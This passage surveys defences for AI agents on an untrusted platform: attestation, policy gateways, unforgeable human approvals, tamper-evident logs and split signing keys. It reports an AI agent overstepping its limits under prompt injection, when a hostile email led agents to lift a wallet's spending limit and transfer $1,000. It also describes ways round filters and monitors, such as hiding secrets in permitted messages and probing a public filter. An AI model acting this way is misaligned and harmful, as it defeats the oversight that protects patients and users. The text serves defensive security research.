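A buyer of stolen notes will not ask for an approval, so approvals for secrets must be checked before the platform obtains them. If the clinic runs its patient database itself, it can refuse to release a record without an approval. Once the platform has the notes as plaintext, the approval cannot limit where copies go. If the agent only has to forward the notes, the database could encrypt them for the hospital first, so that neither the agent nor the platform can open the file the agent attaches. This does not work if the agent has to summarise the notes, because it needs to read them.

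### One attestation for an agent and its rules

Bodea and colleagues designed Omega, which shields cloud agents from the operator, so that one attestation covers everything that shapes an agent's behaviour. Omega hashes the virtual machine's software, the agent's code, the model, any adapters (add-on files that adjust a model for a particular job) and the policy. When a task ends, it adds hashes of the user's input, the user's own policy and the result, then returns the result with a signed report. If the platform had swapped the model or deleted the clinic's rule, the report would not match the values the clinic expected.

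Hashing a large model is slow, so Omega does it once and reuses the result. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while the input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Attestation could therefore delay a first request by almost 26 seconds, and later ones by much less.

The agent has no network connection of its own. It passes each tool call, and each message to another agent, to a policy engine that runs outside the agent's part of memory. The engine compares the call with a list of permitted destinations, functions and arguments. A rule can also limit how often the agent calls a function or require the user's permission. For example, the clinic could let the agent send one patient's notes to one hospital once, after a clinician agrees. Omega logs every decision and returns the relevant part of the log with the result.

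Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five kinds of attack that used hostile text. Without policies, the attacks succeeded about 98% of the time with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. With policies, none succeeded, although one kind failed only because the system asked the user for confirmation. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the model's response time. The hostile text still disrupted legitimate work. The model made the correct tool call for 99% of legitimate requests when no hostile text was present, 71% when it was, and 81% when the policies were also active.

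The researchers wrote these policies for attacks they already knew, so the results show that the engine enforces its rules but not that a clinic would write the right ones. The tests also did not involve a malicious operator. Omega's protection against one depends on the hardware and on a computer-checked proof of the attestation protocol, which assumes that the hardware's attestations are genuine. The prototype lacked the privilege levels meant to separate agents from the policy engine, and the tests ran without the measured boot the design requires.

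### A protected machine just for the gateway

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox could take over a gateway in the same virtual machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the agent and the gateway in separate protected virtual machines. The agent's machine can reach the network and the disk only through the gateway's machine, and the hardware's firmware keeps the host from reading or altering what passes between them.

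Airlock gives the agent fake passwords. The gateway replaces them with the real ones only in requests that the policy allows, so an agent that finds another route to the network cannot log in to the clinic's accounts. The platform cannot bypass the gateway to log in either, provided the clinic delivers the real passwords directly to the attested gateway and the platform has no other copy.

A receiving website can check Airlock's attestation and learn which policy applies to the agent. A hospital could accept letters only from agents behind a gateway with an approval rule, and so help enforce that rule. But the hospital would depend on the hardware, and an attacker with a stolen attestation key could imitate such a gateway. Abdollahi and colleagues add that attestation does not prove that the agent is honest. It would also miss a later compromise like the one at NEAR AI.

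Airlock is further from practical use than Omega because it needs Arm processor features that no commercial chip offered when the researchers built it. They tested a version that imitates those features on a small development board, and data moved between the agent and the gateway 51% to 70% more slowly than in a single machine. That slowdown would matter little for a clinic's letters.

### Proving that a filter ran

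*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes a check for customers who suspect an agent's developer of skipping an advertised safety filter. The developer runs an open-source filter and a private agent in a protected area on AWS. An attestation covers the filter's code and a hash of the user's message and the reply, so a customer can confirm, without seeing the developer's instructions to the agent, that the filter handled that reply.

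Because the customer trusts AWS to measure the code correctly, this design exposes a dishonest developer but not a dishonest AWS. The protected area slowed filtering and replies by 25% to 38%. The rented machine cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as the smallest ordinary machine that could run the agent.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the filter made the right decision. One of the tested filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the filter's code is public, a malicious developer can test inputs on a private copy until something harmful gets through. Exact rules are less vulnerable to this than filters that judge meaning, but they can still let secrets through. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes attested policies between parties that distrust each other, and acknowledges that a malicious component could hide secrets in outputs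 that the policy permits. For example, an agent allowed to send appointment reminders could encode a diagnosis in their wording.

### Human approval that a platform cannot forge

A gateway that waits for a clinician's approval has to know that the clinician gave it. If the platform supplies the web page with the "approve" button, it can supply the click as well. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, set out what a protocol needs to prevent this. "I-HITL" stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop". Their central requirement is

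Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 ⟹ the human approved m

Here m is the proposed action, π is the evidence of approval, and vk is the key that the service carrying out the action uses to check that evidence.

They prove that no usable protocol can meet this requirement if everything between the human and the service passes through a hostile platform. The platform can read and send anything the clinician could, so it can simulate a clinician who agrees to everything and forward the simulated replies. The service receives exactly the messages a real approval would have produced, so if it accepts real approvals, it must also accept forged ones. A password does not help, because the clinician would have to set it up through the platform.

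Emailed codes fail for the same reason when an agent can read the inbox. In one experiment, a cryptocurrency wallet had a $10 spending limit, and its provider emailed a code to confirm any change to the limit. With seven of the ten models tested, a hostile email got the agent to remove the limit in at least one of 50 attempts. In a complete run with one of the weaker models, the agent then transferred $1,000 to the attacker. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models.

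The solution requires a device that the platform does not control, with protected links to the clinician and the service. The device must either show the clinician something the platform cannot read or receive something from the clinician that the platform cannot forge. Its link with the service must meet the same kind of condition. In practice, the service needs evidence from the manufacturer that the device generated its own signing key. Otherwise, the platform could register its own key when the clinician first sets up the device.

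| Device | Can the service rely on it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phone with the researchers' app, Countersign | Yes, even if the clinician tries to delegate | The app shows the action, and secure hardware signs it only after a fingerprint or face check |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a Countersign app | Yes, even if the clinician tries to delegate | It has its own screen and physical controls |
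| Bank card in a card reader | Only if the clinician is honest | The clinician could give the agent a way to approve |
| Security key that only needs a touch | No | It has no screen, so the clinician cannot see what the touch approves |
| Ordinary login app with an "approve" button | No | The service cannot confirm that the key is in the device |
| Code sent by text or email | No | An agent may be able to read the code |

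A busy clinician might want the agent to approve its own requests. The strongest version of I-HITL prevents this because the clinician cannot copy the key out of the device or turn off the physical confirmation. On Android, each Countersign approval also includes a new statement from Google that the phone's software is intact. The iPhone version depends on the phone's owner not having removed Apple's restrictions.

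Breckenridge and colleagues considered an agent that has taken over the user's computer. Their proof concerns what the adversary can read and send, so it applies equally to a malicious company in that position. But they assume the service is honest and does exactly what the human approved. If the clinic's platform also runs the service that checks signatures, the platform can ignore them, so the check has to take place at the hospital or in the clinic's own database.

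The approval also has to identify the action precisely. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional company whose policy requires an approval to name the email's recipient and include a hash of the attachment. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the authorisation server had no matching approval, so the email broke the policy. The clinic's approvals would also need a single-use number, so that the platform couldn't reuse an old approval for a second letter.

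A clinician can recognise a patient's name on a phone screen but not a file's hash, so the platform could display one patient's name with the hash of another patient's record. To prevent this, the database would have to confirm that the name and hash belong to the same patient before releasing anything. I-HITL also does not deal with clinicians who approve everything without reading it, or with a platform that withholds messages. If a clinician cancels an approval and the platform drops the cancellation, the approval remains valid until it expires. Short expiry times reduce this risk, but clinicians then have to approve delayed letters again.

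### Hash trees and outside witnesses

A clinic that can't prevent every deviation needs a log that the platform can't rewrite undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the operator does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator. A hash tree lets outsiders detect later changes without keeping a full copy of the log.

Suppose that a log has four entries, a, b, c and d. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, until one hash remains:

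R = H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) )

This final hash, R, is the root. If anyone changes an entry, the root changes. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and customers keep the signed copy.

To show that c is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. The clinic computes H(c) itself, combines it with these two values in the right order and checks that the result is R. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

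A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the old log has four entries and root R. If four more entries arrive and their combined hash is Q, the new root should be H(R ‖ Q). The operator sends Q, and the clinic hashes it with its saved copy of R. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Logs of other sizes can need a few more hashes.

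These proofs expose a fork only when people who have seen different versions of the log compare their roots. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, are undeniable evidence of a fork.

A witness, which is an outside organisation, makes this comparison routine. It stores the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. Customers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. Witnesses see only hashes and entry counts, so they learn how fast the log grows but not what the patients' letters contain.

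Suppose the clinic requires signatures from three of five witnesses. Two versions of the log would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. One corrupt witness is therefore enough to make a fork possible. With n witnesses and k required signatures, the operator needs at least 2k − n corrupt witnesses to fork the log. Requiring four of the five raises that number to three, but if two witnesses are offline, nobody can obtain a valid new root.

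### Events that never reach the log

A hash tree protects only the entries the operator puts into it. If the platform sends a letter and never records it, all inclusion and consistency proofs remain valid, and the witnesses sign as usual. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents with copies of its hashes on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

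Zhao turns this into a short proof. Suppose two months are identical except that in one the agent sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. An auditor who sees only the agent's log receives the same records for both months and has to reach the same conclusion about both, so a finding that the agent followed the policy would be false for one of them. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's hashes don't help, because the unlogged email changes none of them.

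Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to a real coding agent's log, then made the software write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a model's reply, and in the other half it invented a sentence. The hash chain passed verification every time. They also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

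Careful reading does not solve the problem either, since the best AI reviewer in another test noticed only about half of the alterations. Dai and colleagues instead kept a second record, outside the agent's software, of the messages between that software and the model. Comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

The second record was reliable because the researchers controlled it. On a managed platform, the equivalent record would belong to the operator, so the clinic would need a record from another source. In these tests, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' record exactly. But on Bedrock, the model's developer has no such copy, so the clinic would have to use the hospitals' mail records instead.

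Those records can show that the rule failed if the clinic's list of approvals is complete, but showing that the rule always held is much harder. Zhao points out that this would require independent records that could reveal any violation. If the clinic has records from nine of the ten hospitals it writes to, it cannot check for letters to the tenth, or to an address it does not know about.

Honest operators can lose log entries too. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool call may run. When the database used a faster setting that confirms entries before saving them permanently, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent to clients. All the hash chains still passed verification, because removing the newest entries from a chain leaves a shorter valid chain.

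Shaw's main design saves each decision to the log before sending it to the client, and withholds the decision if the save fails. In 70 test runs with crashes, network failures and full disks, covering 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that reached a client. But it sometimes also contained decisions that arrived too late or not at all, so an entry does not prove that the action took place. At low load, saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On the test laptop, the system could make about 58 decisions a second for one customer, far more than a clinic needs.

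These failures were accidents, but a malicious operator can deliberately skip both the decision and the record. Airlock makes this harder by opening each new encrypted web connection only after an outside ledger has stored its record. If an intruder later takes over the gateway, earlier records survive, except for a few seconds' worth covering file operations, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. This depends on whoever runs the ledger being honest, so the clinic should not choose one run by the company it is trying to check.

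The hospital could go further and refuse any letter that arrives without an inclusion proof and witness signatures. Every letter it accepted would then be in the log. Web browsers use a similar rule when they reject website certificates that lack a promise of public logging. Shaw notes that the log's operator then has some time to add the certificate, and auditors discover a broken promise only afterwards. Requiring proof of an existing entry avoids that delay, but the hospital may have to wait for the witnesses before it can accept an urgent referral.

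### Old states and duplicate gateways

A protected gateway must record which approvals clinicians have cancelled and which it has already used. If it stores this list on the platform's disk, the operator can roll it back to an earlier version. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), which describes secure storage for protected virtual machines, these machines have no trusted counter of their own, so they need an outside party to keep track of the latest state.

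Contacting that party after every change would be slow, so CVM-Store groups changes into periods. The host can still undo changes that the outside party has not yet confirmed. In the safer mode, the gateway waits for one period's confirmation before making further changes, so at most one period is at risk. In the faster mode, up to two are at risk. If each period lasted five seconds, the host could undo a cancellation made in the last five seconds in the safer mode, or the last ten in the faster mode. A clinic could wait for the outside party's confirmation before telling the clinician that a cancellation has succeeded, so that the clinician doesn't rely on one the host can still undo.

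Counters may not stop the platform from running two copies of the gateway at once. Each copy could accept the same single-use approval, because neither has a record of what the other has done. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications designed for Intel's SGX and found 14 vulnerable to this kind of copying, including three that already used counters to prevent rollback. Databases were especially exposed, because an attacker could connect users to different copies and show each a different version of the data.

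The two gateways have to share a record that the platform cannot duplicate. An outside service could keep this record and mark each approval as used, or the hospital could keep it and refuse any approval number it has already received. The hospital's check would not stop the platform from using the same approval at two hospitals, unless the approval specified one of them.

### Splitting approvals between companies

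Many hospitals will not want to verify approvals from every clinic that writes to them. A clinic could instead hire a second company to hold a signing key that hospitals recognise. The platform would prepare each letter, and the second company would sign it only after checking the approval from the clinician's phone. The second company would need the letter's hash and the recipient, but not the cardiology notes. Security standards have long recommended dividing work this way. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a control in NIST's security catalogue that requires organisations to separate duties, and another that protects audit records from unauthorised changes.

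This moves the clinic's trust from the platform to the company with the key. To avoid relying on one company, the clinic can divide the key among several. Suppose the key is 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. Three companies each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). A company learns nothing from its own point about where the line crosses the axis, but any two companies can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

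If two companies combined their points to recover the key, whichever did the calculation could then sign alone. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting the companies produce a joint signature without assembling the key. Requiring separate signatures from two companies is simpler, if hospitals will accept it.

Splitting the key among three companies so that any two can use it also keeps the service running if one company fails. If each company is offline 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, this system is unavailable about 0.0003% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a system that needs both of two companies. But the platform then has three possible pairs of companies to corrupt instead of one.

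The arrangement assumes that the companies will not collude and that nobody can take over two of them at once. If each company had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of two given companies both having one that year would be 0.01%. A shared cloud provider or a flaw in software that both companies run could raise that chance to nearly 1%.

Each company must also check the clinician's signature itself. If the second company signs anything the platform marks as approved by the clinician, the platform can forge an approval without bribing anyone or breaking into their systems.
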